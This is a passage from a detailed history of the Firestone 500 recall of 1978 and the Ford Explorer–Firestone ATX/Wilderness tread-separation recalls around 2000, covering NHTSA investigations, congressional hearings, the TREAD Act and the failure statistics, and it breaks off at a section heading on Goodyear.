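When Ford agreed to recall the Pinto in June 1978, NHTSA was four months into an investigation of the Firestone 500, a steel-belted radial tire. By October Firestone had agreed to the largest tire recall in history. The two scandals overlapped so closely that an editorial cartoonist combined them. *Together Again in the Headlines* (Winter, 2000) describes the cartoon, in which a police officer beside a burned-out Pinto with four flat tires tells another officer that the driver had Firestone 500s, so they ruled it a suicide.

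Pinto fires were rare, but the Firestone 500 failed so often that dealers across the country were taking it back. Investigators could therefore work with failure rates, which they never could with the Pinto's fuel tank.

### Why the tire came apart

In a radial tire, the body cords run straight across from rim to rim, with belts of steel wire between them and the tread. The cords in older bias-ply tires cross at an angle. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Firestone 500 Steel Belted Radials*, Firestone began making radials in late 1971 and early 1972 under pressure from Goodyear and Michelin, almost two years before it had fully developed and installed modern machinery for building them.

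The weak point was the bond between the rubber and the brass-coated wire in the belts. Where the bond failed, the tread or the belts could come loose from the rest of the tire.

In September 1973 Thomas Robertson, Firestone's director of development, told the company's managers that it was making "an inferior quality radial tire" whose belts would separate at the edges at high mileage, as Time reported in *But Firestone continued to sell a troubled tire*. Over the next five years Firestone made and sold nearly 24 million 500s at about $50 each. It changed the rubber compound around the wires during that time, but dealers and large customers, including General Motors and Shell, kept complaining.

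The best record of how often the tire failed is the adjustment rate, the share of tires that a maker takes back under warranty for credit or a replacement. The Center for Auto Safety gives these figures for January 1971 to March 1978:

| | Tires made | Tires adjusted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone 500 steel-belted radials | 23.5 million | 4.1 million | 17.5% |
| Firestone's other radials | 30.3 million | 1.6 million | 5.5% |

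NHTSA obtained figures from five other major manufacturers for similar periods and found that the 500's adjustment rate was at least twice that of any other maker or tire line. It announced this in July 1978 in a news release collected in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Announces New Markings for Motor Vehicle Controls* (1978), a file named after an unrelated release. At the time, NHTSA put the number of adjusted 500s at more than 1.5 million, far below the Center's 4.1 million. The gap may exist because Firestone was still refusing to answer many of the agency's questions, and NHTSA did not release internal company documents until that December.

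The 17.5 percent adjustment rate includes tires that did not blow out. Owners also complained of out-of-round tires, which are more a nuisance than a danger, and a generous dealer could take back a tire with little wrong with it. But Firestone's dealers had the same reasons to be generous with its other radials.

### Warnings before 1978

In June 1974 a Firestone 500 tire blew out on the Neal family's car near Las Vegas. The crash killed the parents and crippled one child. Firestone eventually settled with the five surviving children for $1.4 million, according to Time's *Congress looks at radial tires*.

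A state police officer in Alabama also died in 1974 after a 500 failed. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, responded with a study by Collard (1977), *Report on an Investigation of the High Speed Hazards of Steel Belted Radial Tires on Police Cars*. It warned that steel-belted radials tended to fail at high speed and suggested that police forces not use them, but it did not single out the 500.

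In May 1975, NHTSA had provisionally found that a different Firestone tire with the same name, the bias-ply 500, failed Standard 109, according to Judge Manos's *Memorandum of Opinion*. The standard tests tires for endurance and high-speed running on a laboratory wheel. The agency dropped the bias-ply case, started another under the same standard on the radial, and quietly dropped that one too, according to the Center for Auto Safety. Firestone did recall 400,000 radials in 1977 for failing the standard.

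### The survey that Firestone tried to suppress

In November 1977 the Center urged Firestone to recall the 500. The next month NHTSA announced a survey of 100,000 owners of cars with radial tires. When Firestone learned that the results were bad for it, the company sued in federal court in Cleveland to stop their release.

NHTSA opened its defect investigation in February 1978, based on more than 500 complaints about Firestone's steel-belted radials. The complaints described ten accidents and two injuries, and NHTSA mentioned no deaths.

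Firestone's lawsuit failed to keep the survey secret. The Center had requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and NHTSA accidentally included an internal memo that described the results. The Center published it on March 30. Firestone's lawyers then questioned government employees, consumer advocates and reporters under oath about the leak. Nader argued in *Firestone's Charted Course in Tire Safety Flap Questioned* that millions of Americans would not have heard of the problem without this legal fight. Nader had helped found the Center and was not neutral, but many complaints did arrive. By July NHTSA had more than 6,000 reports to analyze, though some probably came from Firestone's own files.

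### The hearings and the finding

The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, chaired by John Moss, a California Democrat, held hearings on three days in May and one in July. Its report, *The safety of Firestone 500 steel belted radial tires* (1978), came out in August with dissenting views. The Center for Auto Safety quotes the report's main conclusion, that Firestone had known of the danger and "in the exercise of clear and conscious choice" allowed the deaths to happen.

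The subcommittee inferred from the high early adjustment rates, the speed with which Firestone settled damage claims and its efforts to improve the tire that the company knew about the defect. Those efforts are weak evidence, since any responsible manufacturer would make them. Robertson's memo is much stronger evidence, because in it one of Firestone's own directors predicted the failure.

On July 9 NHTSA announced its initial determination that the tire had a safety-related defect. The reports alleged more than 14,000 tire failures, 29 deaths, more than 50 injuries and hundreds of accidents with property damage. With 23.5 million tires produced, that was about one reported failure for every 1,700 tires, close to the one in 1,860 that had satisfied the judges in *Wheels*. NHTSA used the language of that decision, stating that the tires had "failed in significant numbers." It asked for an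 immediate recall and scheduled a public hearing for August 7.

### Blaming the owners

Firestone's executives blamed the failures on poor maintenance and bad driving habits, according to Invention & Technology's *Getting It Wrong*. According to Nader, they also used hot pavement as an excuse. These explanations had some merit. An underinflated tire flexes more as it rolls and gets hotter, and heat weakens the bond between rubber and steel. NHTSA's record of the 1977 recall, *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co*, lists underinflation, overloading and high speed as conditions that could lead to the separations.

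This defense did not work under *Wheels*, which treated foreseeable neglect as normal use. It also failed to explain why the 500 did so much worse than other radials. Goodyear owners forgot to check their tire pressure too, so Firestone would have had to show that its customers were at least twice as careless. NHTSA's investigators found that the 500 performed better after Firestone changed its internal construction in 1976, an improvement that driver neglect could not explain.

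### What Firestone agreed to

Transportation Secretary Brock Adams announced an agreement with Firestone on October 20, 1978, after months of negotiations that Time's *Firestone rolls them back* called angry. NHTSA and Firestone signed the final terms on November 29. Firestone would replace for free the 500s and similar tires sold from September 1, 1975, including those it had made for General Motors, Montgomery Ward and Shell. The recall covered only tires made before May 1976, or before January 1977 for one tread design, because NHTSA's investigators had seen improvement in later tires.

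The law required free replacement only for about three years after purchase, so Firestone did not have to replace tires sold before September 1975. Owners of those older tires got a warning that NHTSA considered the tires defective and an offer of new ones at half price. NHTSA had asked for a full recall, but Firestone refused. The oldest tires, including those Firestone was making when Robertson wrote the memo, therefore got the weakest remedy.

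Delay favored the company for the same reason. Nader estimated that a court fight would take at least two years, by which time most of the tires would have worn out or blown out. Even with an agreement, replacing 7.5 million tires would take about a year and a half at the rate Firestone promised, which was more than 400,000 new tires a month.

### Counting the tires, the victims and the cost

Sources give several sizes for the recall.

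| Tires | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Tires due for free replacement, including some no longer in use | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| 7.5 million | Those still on the road | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| 6 million | Older tires offered for exchange at half price | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| 14.5 million | All tires "recalled" | Center for Auto Safety |
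| 8.7 million | What the recall "eventually totaled" | Invention & Technology |

The 14.5 million must include the half-price tires, since no count of free replacements comes near it. The 7.5 million and 6 million add up to 13.5 million. The Press' *Tyre recall* (1978) reported that Firestone Canada would recall about a million more, which would account for the difference. That may be a coincidence, because NHTSA has no authority over tires sold in Canada. The 8.7 million may be the number that owners handed in.

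By October NHTSA had reports of 41 deaths and 65 injuries, up from 29 and just over 50 in July. The increase probably reflects late reports of old crashes rather than twelve new deaths in three months. NHTSA described all the casualties as "allegedly" due to the tires. The injury count is almost certainly too low. Crashes killed 47,671 Americans in 1977 and injured hundreds of thousands, so a count of only 65 injuries to 41 deaths suggests that most people who survived a blowout never reported it to the government.

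Firestone estimated that the recall could cost as much as $230 million, or $23 for each of 10 million tires. Its Canadian company used the same unit cost, $23 million for a million tires. Nader had expected a recall of 13 million tires to cost $130 million, or about $40 million after allowing for tax write-offs and owners who never brought their tires in. Invention & Technology judged that the recall nearly crushed Firestone and may have helped the Japanese tire maker Bridgestone buy it in 1988.

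### The penalty and the second recall

The only fine came in May 1980, when NHTSA penalized Firestone $500,000, according to the Center for Auto Safety. The fine was for knowingly selling 400,000 tires from 1973 and 1974 that did not meet the high-speed requirement of Standard 109, and it came to $1.25 a tire. Firestone had recalled those tires in 1977. The fine was not for the 41 deaths, and the 1978 settlement barred NHTSA from fining Firestone over the main recall.

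The Center also attacked the cutoff dates. In September 1979 it petitioned NHTSA to extend the recall, using Firestone's own documents and new complaints to argue that the later tires failed in the same way. Firestone replaced its top management in the spring of 1980, and that July it recalled about 5.1 million more tires, according to NHTSA's entry for the second recall, also titled *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co*. The improvement that NHTSA relied on in 1978 had evidently not made the later tires safe. This weakens one of the agency's answers to the charge that owners were at fault, but not the comparison with other makers' tires.

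In *An Engineering Safety Analysis of the Steel Belted Radial Tire*, the engineer McCarthy (1980) weighed the 500's risk against the safety benefits of steel-belted radials in general. This is a fair defense of the technology but a weak defense of the 500, because buyers could get the same benefits from other radials that owners returned far less often.

### What persuaded NHTSA

In October 1978 the agency listed the evidence it had used to decide which tires to recall. It had examined Firestone's adjustment rates over several years, other manufacturers' rates, changes in the tire's construction, and differences between sizes and between factories. It had then compared these findings with individual complaints, and it did not list the number of deaths as evidence.

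The adjustment rates were also the evidence least open to distortion by publicity. The Center's figures end in March 1978, the month the survey leaked, so customers had returned nearly all of those tires before the story became national news. Most of the complaints arrived after that, so publicity could have influenced them.

But high return rates alone had not led NHTSA to act, and it had dropped its earlier case on the radial. Consumer complaints and the Center's campaign got the agency to ask for the figures, which then established the case. Publicity probably had more influence on Firestone. Its chairman, Richard Riley, said the company had agreed to the recall because of publicity, not because the tires were defective. In remarks quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Firestone's Second Big Tire Blowout*, he explained that "the thought that there is a defect has been implanted so strongly"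 that Firestone had to reassure its customers. Ford had said much the same about the Pinto four months earlier, and both companies were facing lawsuits in which admitting a defect would have hurt them.

### Deaths per tire and deaths per car

By the simplest calculation, the Pinto looks about eight times as deadly as the Firestone 500. Other ways of counting shrink the gap or remove it.

| | Firestone 500 | Pinto |
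|---|---|---|
| Deaths reported to or found by NHTSA | 41 | 27 |
| Number made | 23.5 million tires | 1.9 million cars |
| Deaths per million made | 1.7 | 14 |
| Deaths per million cars, at four tires a car | 7 | 14 |
| Deaths per million cars a year | 2.3 to 3.5 | about 3 |

The third row compares single tires with whole cars, although each car has four tires. The fourth row corrects for that but not for time in use. Some of the Pintos had been on the road for seven years, while many of the tires had been in use for only two or three. The tire rate in the last row is based on the assumption that the average 500 had spent between two and three years on a car by the time of the recall. The Pinto figure is the FARS rate for January 1975 to mid-1977. Whether it is higher or lower than the tire rate depends entirely on a guess about how long the tires lasted.

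The deaths are also hard to compare because the Firestone count depended on complaints, while FARS did not. A driver who swerved off the road after a blowout could easily be mistaken for a careless one. Winter, however, linked the Pinto to more than 60 deaths, which would more than double the Pinto's figures in the third and fourth rows.

Neither death count excludes people who would have died in an ordinary small car or on ordinary tires. Schwartz's comparison gives a rough correction for the Pinto. There is no matching figure for the Firestone 500, because NHTSA compared it with rival tires by returns rather than deaths.

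## Firestone ATX and Wilderness tires up to the August 2000 recall

In 1978, the share of tires that owners returned under warranty had exposed problems with the Firestone 500. Twenty years later, Firestone relied on the same measure to judge two newer tires, the Radial ATX and its successor, the Wilderness AT. Their return rates were roughly in the middle of the company's range, even though their treads were coming off at highway speed.

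Warranty returns were probably a poor guide because the tread usually separated only after several years, when a tire had little warranty value left and its owner had less reason to return it. An owner who had crashed would file a claim for damages instead. Firestone recorded these claims but did not use them to judge its tires because it thought there were too few to be meaningful.

### Who had the evidence

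Ford launched the Explorer in 1990 with 15-inch ATX tires. In September 1993 an Explorer crashed after the tread separated from its left rear tire, which led to the first such claim that Firestone received in the United States. The first fatal crash reported to the company involved a 1992 Explorer in April 1995. NHTSA traced the two tires to plants in Wilson, North Carolina, and Joliette, Quebec. Neither came from the plant in Decatur, Illinois, that later received most of the blame.

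The claims then grew quickly. Firestone received 772 in 1999 alone, according to figures discussed at congressional hearings (House Committee on Commerce, 2001). By September 2000 the total was about 1,800, and more than 1,400 of those claims involved Explorers. NHTSA had received only 46 reports by the end of 1999, because manufacturers did not have to tell it about claims or lawsuits.

Ford had less information than Firestone, because tires are the only part of a new vehicle that the carmaker does not cover under its own warranty. Still, in August 1996 a dealer told Ford's technical hotline about 16 Explorers with thumping tires whose belts visibly distorted when the wheels spun. Clarence Ditlow, the director of the Center for Auto Safety, testified that Ford had given NHTSA a document in July 2000 listing about 1,100 owner reports of blowouts, tread separations and other tire failures.

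Lawyers for crash victims also knew of the failures by 1996. Many kept quiet because they had little confidence in NHTSA and feared that an investigation finding no defect would damage their clients' cases.

Firestone also had evidence from its factories. In September 2000, after telling Congress that its engineers had been unaware of a potential defect until that summer, the company acknowledged that tires had failed a test in 1996 (Los Angeles Times, 2000). Congressional investigators found that eight of 18 tires pulled from production had failed high-speed tests, seven of them from Decatur. Firestone said that it had corrected the flaw and that the flaw was unrelated to tread separation.

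A January 2000 memo showed that the Decatur plant accounted for 57 percent of the separations in 1999 but made only about 18 percent of the tires. Firestone's vice president for quality, Robert Wyant, told the committee that "in hindsight, we should have taken this as a flag."

### Why Ford recommended 26 psi

Ford told Explorer owners to inflate their tires to 26 pounds per square inch (psi), well below the tires' maximum of 35. Ford may have done this to prevent rollovers. A Ford document from October 1989 showed that the Explorer would fail the company's rollover tests at 35 psi, according to an August 2000 report in the Los Angeles Times. The lower pressure reduced the chance of a rollover but made the tires more likely to overheat.

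Ford had particular reason to worry about rollovers because it was replacing the Bronco II, a small sport utility vehicle whose rollovers led to hundreds of lawsuits that Ford settled. On an Arizona test track, an Explorer prototype did worse than the Bronco II in extreme steering maneuvers, the Los Angeles Times reported that October. The prototype also had a lower stability index, which is half the distance between the left and right wheels divided by the height of the center of gravity. A lower index means a vehicle tips more easily. Ford lowered the suspension and the tire pressure but did not widen the vehicle, which would have required a substantial redesign.

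Ford denied that it had traded tire safety for stability. In *Prepared statement of Helen Petrauskas*, its vice president for safety engineering said that the 1991 Explorer had passed the J-turn test, an abrupt turn of the steering wheel at speed, at both 26 and 35 psi. The accusation and her statement may describe different stages of the design. Ford's chief executive, Jacques Nasser, testified that engineers had chosen 26 psi for ride and handling.

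Nasser's better argument was that Ford had also fitted Goodyear tires to Explorers, at the same pressure. He said there were almost 3 million of these tires and that Ford knew of no tread separations among them. He overstated the case, since Ford's complaint file from September 1999 listed 32 possible tread separations, ten of them on Goodyear tires. But low pressure alone could not explain Firestone's record.

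Testers ran the federal high-speed test for tires at 32 psi, so it would not have shown how the tires performed at 26 psi. NHTSA had not substantially updated the test since 1968, although a House subcommittee had urged it to after the Firestone 500 hearings. Firestone executives told Congress that they were still searching for records of any high-speed test at 26 psi. Nasser said that Ford had run its own, over 200 miles at 100 miles per hour or more.

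### Failures abroad

In July 1997 Ford began receiving complaints from Saudi Arabia and neighboring countries about tread separations and crashes in Explorers with 16-inch Wilderness AT tires. A Saudi dealer wrote to the local Firestone dealer in 1998, "Do we have to have a fatality before any action is taken". Similar complaints followed from Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela, some about 15-inch tires.

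Engineers from both companies went to the Middle East in June 1999. Firestone concluded that the tire did not suit the market, that low pressure, poor repairs and long use had caused most of the failures, and that more tires would fail. This was partly true, since Saudi drivers often let air out of their tires to drive off the road. But Firestone had blamed owners of its earlier 500 tire in much the same way, and people in Arizona and Texas also drove fast in great heat.

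Ford began replacing the tires at no charge in the Gulf states in the late summer of 1999, and later did the same in Venezuela, elsewhere in South America, and in Southeast Asia. These campaigns resembled American safety recalls, but Ford did not tell NHTSA about them until the summer of 2000.

Ford did not have to report its tire replacements abroad to NHTSA, because the agency's rules did not apply to foreign campaigns. Still, a Ford memo from March 1999 suggests that both companies had the agency in mind. It recorded that Firestone's lawyers had "major reservations" about notifying Saudi owners, partly because they thought the Transportation Department would then have to be told, since Firestone sold the same tire in the United States. The second page, which Ford at first gave to Congress with the text blacked out, recorded that Ford had a similar concern. Nasser conceded this concern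 but pointed out that Ford had gone ahead with the replacements and had been open with its dealers about them.

The Venezuelan failures also raised the question of whether the Explorer contributed to the rollovers. An internal Ford report noted that Ford had not found frequent rollovers after tire failures in Toyota, General Motors or Chrysler vehicles in Venezuela. Nasser replied that Venezuelan crash data were poor and that the Explorer had a better rollover record than the average sport utility vehicle in the United States.

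### The Southwest survey

In March 1999 Ford asked Firestone for figures to find out whether its American customers had the same problem. Firestone replied with data on warranty returns and called the rate "extremely low." Ford was not satisfied, and that September the two companies began collecting used Wilderness tires from dealers in four cities in the Southwest, where the heat was most like that of the Gulf.

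They collected 243 tires from 63 vehicles. Firestone's staff inspected the tires by eye but cut only seven open. Six had separations at the edge of the steel belts, including one with a crack three-quarters of an inch long. In April 2000 Firestone nevertheless told Ford that the survey had "revealed no deficiencies" and that the tires had performed as expected. Ford was about to close its investigation when NHTSA opened one.

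Tread separation starts inside a tire, so an external inspection could easily miss it. If Firestone had picked the seven tires at random, six failures would imply that at least 42 percent of the surveyed tires had separations, allowing for chance. If it had picked the seven that looked worst, the failures would show much less about the rest. Firestone could also argue that every steel-belted tire begins to separate if driven long enough. The companies could have tested that claim by cutting open worn Goodyear tires, but the survey covered only Wilderness tires.

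### State Farm's warning

State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, covered about one in five American cars. Its researcher Samuel Boyden collected reports from claims offices about parts that seemed to be failing often. On July 22, 1998, he e-mailed NHTSA about 21 reports on ATX tires, 14 of them involving Explorers from the 1991 to 1995 model years. He called the agency about the tires again in the summer of 1999 and that December, with dozens of new cases.

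Nobody at NHTSA followed up before 2000, and the agency had no record of the calls. Its administrator, Sue Bailey, three weeks into the job, first testified that an employee had analyzed the e-mail in a memo and decided against further review. Committee investigators pointed out that NHTSA had written the memo in August 2000 to reconstruct events, and that the employee did not remember the e-mail. Bailey corrected her testimony.

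State Farm may also have warned Firestone. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the insurer had noticed the failures as early as 1997 and had started complaining to the tire maker. Firestone denied receiving any formal report, according to Insurance Journal (2000), and State Farm described its contacts with the company as requests for reimbursement.

Bailey defended NHTSA's inaction by noting that Firestone had made more than 40 million of the tires, and that 21 claims over several years came to two or three a year. This was a reasonable point about the total, but Bailey overlooked that two-thirds of the claims involved one tire on one vehicle. The claims also came from a single insurer, whose staff passed on only the cases they thought worth reporting. So few claims could not prove a defect, but they gave NHTSA good reason to ask Firestone how many it had received. Bailey agreed that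 the agency could have begun an initial assessment in 1998.

NHTSA's budget had also fallen by about a third since 1980 after inflation, and its defects office had 47 people to handle 40,000 to 50,000 complaints a year. But answering Boyden's e-mail would have cost almost nothing, and Bailey did not blame the budget.

### From television report to investigation

On February 7, 2000, the Houston television station KHOU broadcast a report about treads coming off Firestone tires on Explorers. It focused on two deaths and alluded to others. Viewers called the station, which referred them to NHTSA, and other journalists and victims' lawyers brought more complaints. In early March, Ditlow told a tire industry conference that the ATX on Explorers was the next Firestone 500.

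NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on May 2, when it knew of 90 complaints describing 33 crashes, 27 injuries and four deaths. The investigation covered all 47 million ATX and Wilderness tires that Firestone had made since 1991.

Four deaths were enough to open a case because NHTSA needed only a plausible pattern at this stage, not a finding that the tires were defective. It had received as many reports in four months as in the previous nine years, and most involved one kind of failure on one kind of vehicle. It had cited no deaths when it opened the Firestone 500 case in 1978, but three had not been enough in the Pinto case in 1974.

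The count of four deaths also reflected how little NHTSA knew. Representative Fred Upton, who led the inquiry with Billy Tauzin, said that FARS already listed 29 deaths through 1998 in crashes of Explorers with these tires. According to Ditlow, NHTSA did not usually consult FARS until it had opened a case. If the agency had required ten known deaths before investigating, it would still have been waiting long after ten people had died. Opening the case allowed it to demand Firestone's claims, which it had no routine way of seeing.

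### The recall of August 9

NHTSA's count rose quickly once the investigation became public.

| Date in 2000 | Complaints | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| May 2 | 90 | 4 |
| August 1 | 193 | 21 |
| August 9 | over 300 | 46 |
| August 15 | 779 | 62 |
| August 31 | 1,400 | 88 |

The agency eventually linked 271 deaths to the ATX and Wilderness tires, according to FleetOwner. As with the Firestone 500, most of the increase must have come from late reports of earlier crashes.

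Better data mattered as much as the rising count. NHTSA demanded information from both companies in May, and Firestone supplied its claims data in July. Ford asked Firestone for the same data four times, starting on June 6, and received it on July 28. Ford's analysts found that 81 percent of 2,498 complaints involved one tire size, the 15-inch P235/75R15, according to a case study from Auburn University. Tires from the Decatur plant also appeared far more often than its output would predict.

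NHTSA suggested a recall to Firestone on August 4, and the company announced one on August 9. It covered all P235/75R15 ATX tires made since 1991 and Wilderness AT tires of that size made in Decatur. Firestone had made 14.4 million of these tires and estimated that 6.5 million were still in use.

Firestone did not yet know why the treads came off, and it maintained that most of the recalled tires were safe. Under *Wheels*, NHTSA would not have needed an engineering explanation to establish a defect.

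Public Citizen, the consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, later criticized Ford for relying on one database to decide which tires to recall. It argued that Wilderness tires from other plants had the same flawed design. Within three weeks of the recall, NHTSA asked Firestone to add 1.4 million tires, and Firestone declined.

As with the Pinto, the announcement came before there were enough parts. By early September Firestone had replaced nearly 2 million tires. It flew in tires from Japan and paid customers up to $100 for each competitor's tire they bought instead. Ford stopped production at three assembly plants, which freed about 70,000 tires. Tauzin told the hearing that a California family on a two-week waiting list had crashed that weekend after a tread separated.

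### The hearings and the TREAD Act

The House hearing on September 6 lasted more than ten hours. Masatoshi Ono, the chief executive of Bridgestone/Firestone, apologized to the victims' families and accepted personal responsibility. Nasser said Ford had "virtually pried" the claims data from Firestone's hands, and he regretted that Ford had not asked the right questions sooner.

Upton introduced the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act a week after the hearing. Both houses of Congress passed it within a month, and President Clinton signed it on November 1, 2000. Its main provisions responded to what had gone wrong:

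- Manufacturers must regularly send NHTSA early-warning reports on deaths, injuries, property damage and other signs of trouble.
- They must tell the agency when they recall or replace products abroad that are substantially similar to those they sell in the United States.
- The maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations rose from less than $1 million to $15 million, and people who mislead the government about deadly defects can go to prison.
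- Tire makers must replace defective tires free for five years after purchase instead of three.

Congress also ordered NHTSA to update its tire standards and to require warning systems for low tire pressure in new vehicles. NHTSA had proposed both after the Firestone 500 recall but dropped them during the budget cuts of the 1980s.

The early-warning rules NHTSA issued in 2002 would have revealed much of what the agency missed in the 1990s, because Firestone would have had to report its injury claims every quarter. But tire makers report only on tires built in the current year and the previous four, so a 1994 tire that lost its tread in 1999 would not have appeared in the reports.

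### How well early warning has worked

The rules could help only if NHTSA staff read the reports, as State Farm's e-mail had shown. A 2023 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA had missed its own deadlines in 33 of the 35 investigations sampled, according to Automotive Report.

That same month, NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) assessed the reports for Congress. The agency found that the most useful were claims of death, injury and property damage, copies of technical reports from manufacturers' own staff, and notices of foreign recalls. Simple counts of consumer complaints and field reports were the least useful and cost manufacturers a good deal to compile. NHTSA proposed 24 changes, including details of individual property damage claims and revised age limits.

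Totals of returned tires had reassured Ford and Firestone, but claims that identified the tire, plant and vehicle led to the August 2000 recall.

The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) was harsher eight years earlier, in an audit prompted by General Motors' faulty ignition switches. NHTSA gave manufacturers only 24 broad codes for sorting vehicle problems, and the reports were so inconsistent that the heads of its investigative divisions considered them "of little use". The staff who analyzed the reports did not follow standard statistical practice. According to Work Truck, NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, the first of which was to assess and improve the data's quality. The Inspector General's office had been more hopeful in 2004, when it reported significant progress on the act's 22 requirements and on a new computer system for the reports.

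Tire makers began reporting the data in December 2003, and within months it contributed to a recall of some of Firestone's Steeltex tires for light trucks. NHTSA also used the data to assess complaints describing six deaths that involved Steeltex tires outside the recall. Property damage claims for those tires were generally near or below the average for their class. Such a comparison would have been valuable in 1998, when Boyden had 21 cases but could not tell whether other tires did as badly.

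### The break between Ford and Firestone

Ford and Firestone had done business for almost a century, but the recall turned them against each other. Ford insisted that the problem was the tires, not the vehicle. Firestone answered that drivers should be able to pull over safely after losing a tread, and that the Explorer was too prone to roll over. In May 2001 Firestone ended the relationship and stopped seeking new business from Ford.

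On May 22 Ford announced that it would replace every Wilderness AT tire on its vehicles, about 13 million, at no charge to owners. It said it was worried about how the tires would perform as they aged. Ford acknowledged that some of them did not pose a substantial risk but included them to avoid confusing customers. Firestone maintained that the tires were safe.

Ford's program was not a safety recall, and NHTSA continued its own investigation. Ford's offer did not cover tires that owners had put on other makes of vehicle. The agency also thought owners were more likely to respond to a formal defect finding than to a free offer from a company that admitted no defect.

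State attorneys general investigated whether the companies had known about the failures long before the recall. Firestone settled with the states in November 2001 and Ford in December 2002, so the states never had to prove at trial what either company had known.

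## How the government decided which other Firestone tires to recall

Firestone's August 2000 recall left out about 5.6 million Wilderness AT tires of the recalled size made in Wilson and Joliette, according to NHTSA's page *Firestone Tire Recall*. It also left out the 16-inch version, which had failed in Saudi Arabia. On August 31, 2000, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to find out whether these tires had the same defect. Firestone insisted that they were safe, and few of them had failed by then.

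In an initial decision in October 2001, NHTSA found a safety-related defect in Wilderness AT tires of both sizes that Firestone had made to Ford's specifications before May 1998, but only in those on sport utility vehicles (SUVs). Firestone's claims files included 17 deaths linked to the unrecalled tires. The agency's engineers based this finding mainly on failure rates.

### How a tread comes off

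A steel-belted tire has two belts of steel cord under the tread, each with a thin coat of rubber. Rubber sticks poorly to steel, so tire makers plate the cords with brass, but the cut ends at the edge of each belt are bare. The edge of the upper belt is also the point of highest strain in the tire, because the material changes abruptly there from stiff steel to soft rubber. Small cracks start at the cord ends.

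The cracks grow a little longer with every turn of the wheel. They spread from one cord end to the next around the tire, then sideways between the belts. Sanjay Govindjee, a Berkeley engineering professor whom Firestone hired, modeled the process on a computer. In the model, a crack one millimeter deep around the whole tire took no more than about 40,000 miles to reach a critical length, somewhere between 10 and 25 millimeters, after which it grew faster with each turn. Eventually so little rubber holds the upper belt that centrifugal force at highway speed throws off the belt and tread.

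The wedge is a strip of rubber between the belts at each edge. It keeps the belts' cord ends farther apart, which reduces the strain on the rubber between them, so cracks start later and grow more slowly. NHTSA found that wedges in the older Wilderness AT tires were generally thinner than in rival tires and often thinner than Firestone's own target.

The tread pattern made this worse because the tires had unusually large shoulder pockets, the gaps between the heavy blocks of rubber at the edge of the tread. Barry's Tire Tech's *The Ford / Firestone Controversy*, written by a former tire design engineer, explains that rubber flows out of the pockets and into the blocks during molding, which squeezes the layers underneath. NHTSA's laboratories found that wedges were pinched under the pockets and that cracks started there.

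Even a good radial tire may crack if driven long enough, but it should wear out first. To compare the Wilderness AT with rival tires, NHTSA collected used tires at random from hot states. A laboratory examined more than 300 of them with shearography, which uses laser images of a tire under stress to reveal separations inside it. Among Wilderness AT tires whose tread was at least 30 percent worn, about 30 percent had reached one of the four worst of seven stages of separation. Only one rival tire had reached any of those four stages, and 44 percent of comparably worn rivals had no separation.

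### Claims per million tires

NHTSA based its statistics on claims made to Firestone, meaning lawsuits, reports of injury, and reports of property damage worth more than the tire. Each claim in Firestone's database included the tire's full identification code, so investigators knew where and when the company had made the tire. Many complaints to the agency lacked that information, and warranty returns included too many unrelated problems.

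Claims for the recalled ATX tires eventually reached about 1,000 per million tires from the Decatur plant, almost 200 from Wilson and almost 100 from Joliette. Decatur tires began to fail after one to two years, Wilson tires after two to three, and Joliette tires after three to four. NHTSA never found out why the plants differed.

Firestone argued that its Wilderness AT tires had a "dramatically better" claims history than the recalled tires. But it was comparing young tires from all its plants with older tires from its worst plant. A two-year-old Joliette tire will have almost no claims whether it is sound or defective.

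NHTSA therefore compared tires from the same plant at similar ages. One comparison used claims from the first 56 months after each plant began making each type of tire.

| Claims per million tires | Recalled ATX, 15-inch | Wilderness AT, 15-inch | Wilderness AT, 16-inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 3.2 | 23.3 | 6.3 |
| Joliette | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The 15-inch Wilderness AT looks far worse than the ATX, the tire it replaced, but publicity probably explains some of the gap. The ATX figures cover incidents before September 1995, when few drivers had heard of the problem. The 15-inch Wilderness figures run to April 2001, by which time the problem was widely known. The 16-inch figures stop before the August 2000 recall, so they are a fairer guide, and they are still somewhat higher than the ATX's.

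NHTSA's other comparison is better, because publicity should have affected both groups equally. It covers tires that the two plants made in 1996, the only year when they made large numbers of both models, and counts claims up to March 2001. The ATX had 45.6 claims per million, the 15-inch Wilderness AT 69.9 and the 16-inch 62.0. The ATX rate comes from only 13 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 78. The comparison suggests that the newer Wilderness AT tires were no better than tires Firestone had already declared defective, though it doesn't prove that they were worse.

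### Allowing for tires that wear out

Dividing claims by the number of tires produced has another flaw, which gets more serious as the tires age. The number produced includes worn tires that owners have scrapped, which can no longer fail. By Firestone's own model, fewer than 40 percent of the Wilderness AT tires would still be in service after five years.

| Year of use | Tires in service | Claims that year | Claims per million made | Claims per million in service |
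|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 950,000 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 600,000 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 5 | 400,000 | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | | 199 | 199 | 370 |

The total in the last column is the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of each year's risk for the tires still in use. A tire that stays on the road for all five years has about a 370 in a million chance of producing a claim, almost twice the figure based on production. In this example, the yearly risk rises tenfold between the second and fifth years, while claims per million tires made rise only about fourfold.

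When NHTSA plotted the cumulative hazard, the curves for the unrecalled Wilson and Joliette tires rose much like those for the ATX tires from the same plants. The unrecalled tires were at an earlier point on the curve. Joliette's ATX tires had once had very few claims too, but by March 2001 they had 324, with nine deaths. The engineers concluded that the unrecalled tires would follow the same pattern if owners kept driving on them.

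This was a forecast and could have been wrong, but waiting for certainty would have meant letting the tires reach the age at which they came apart.

### Firestone against Goodyear

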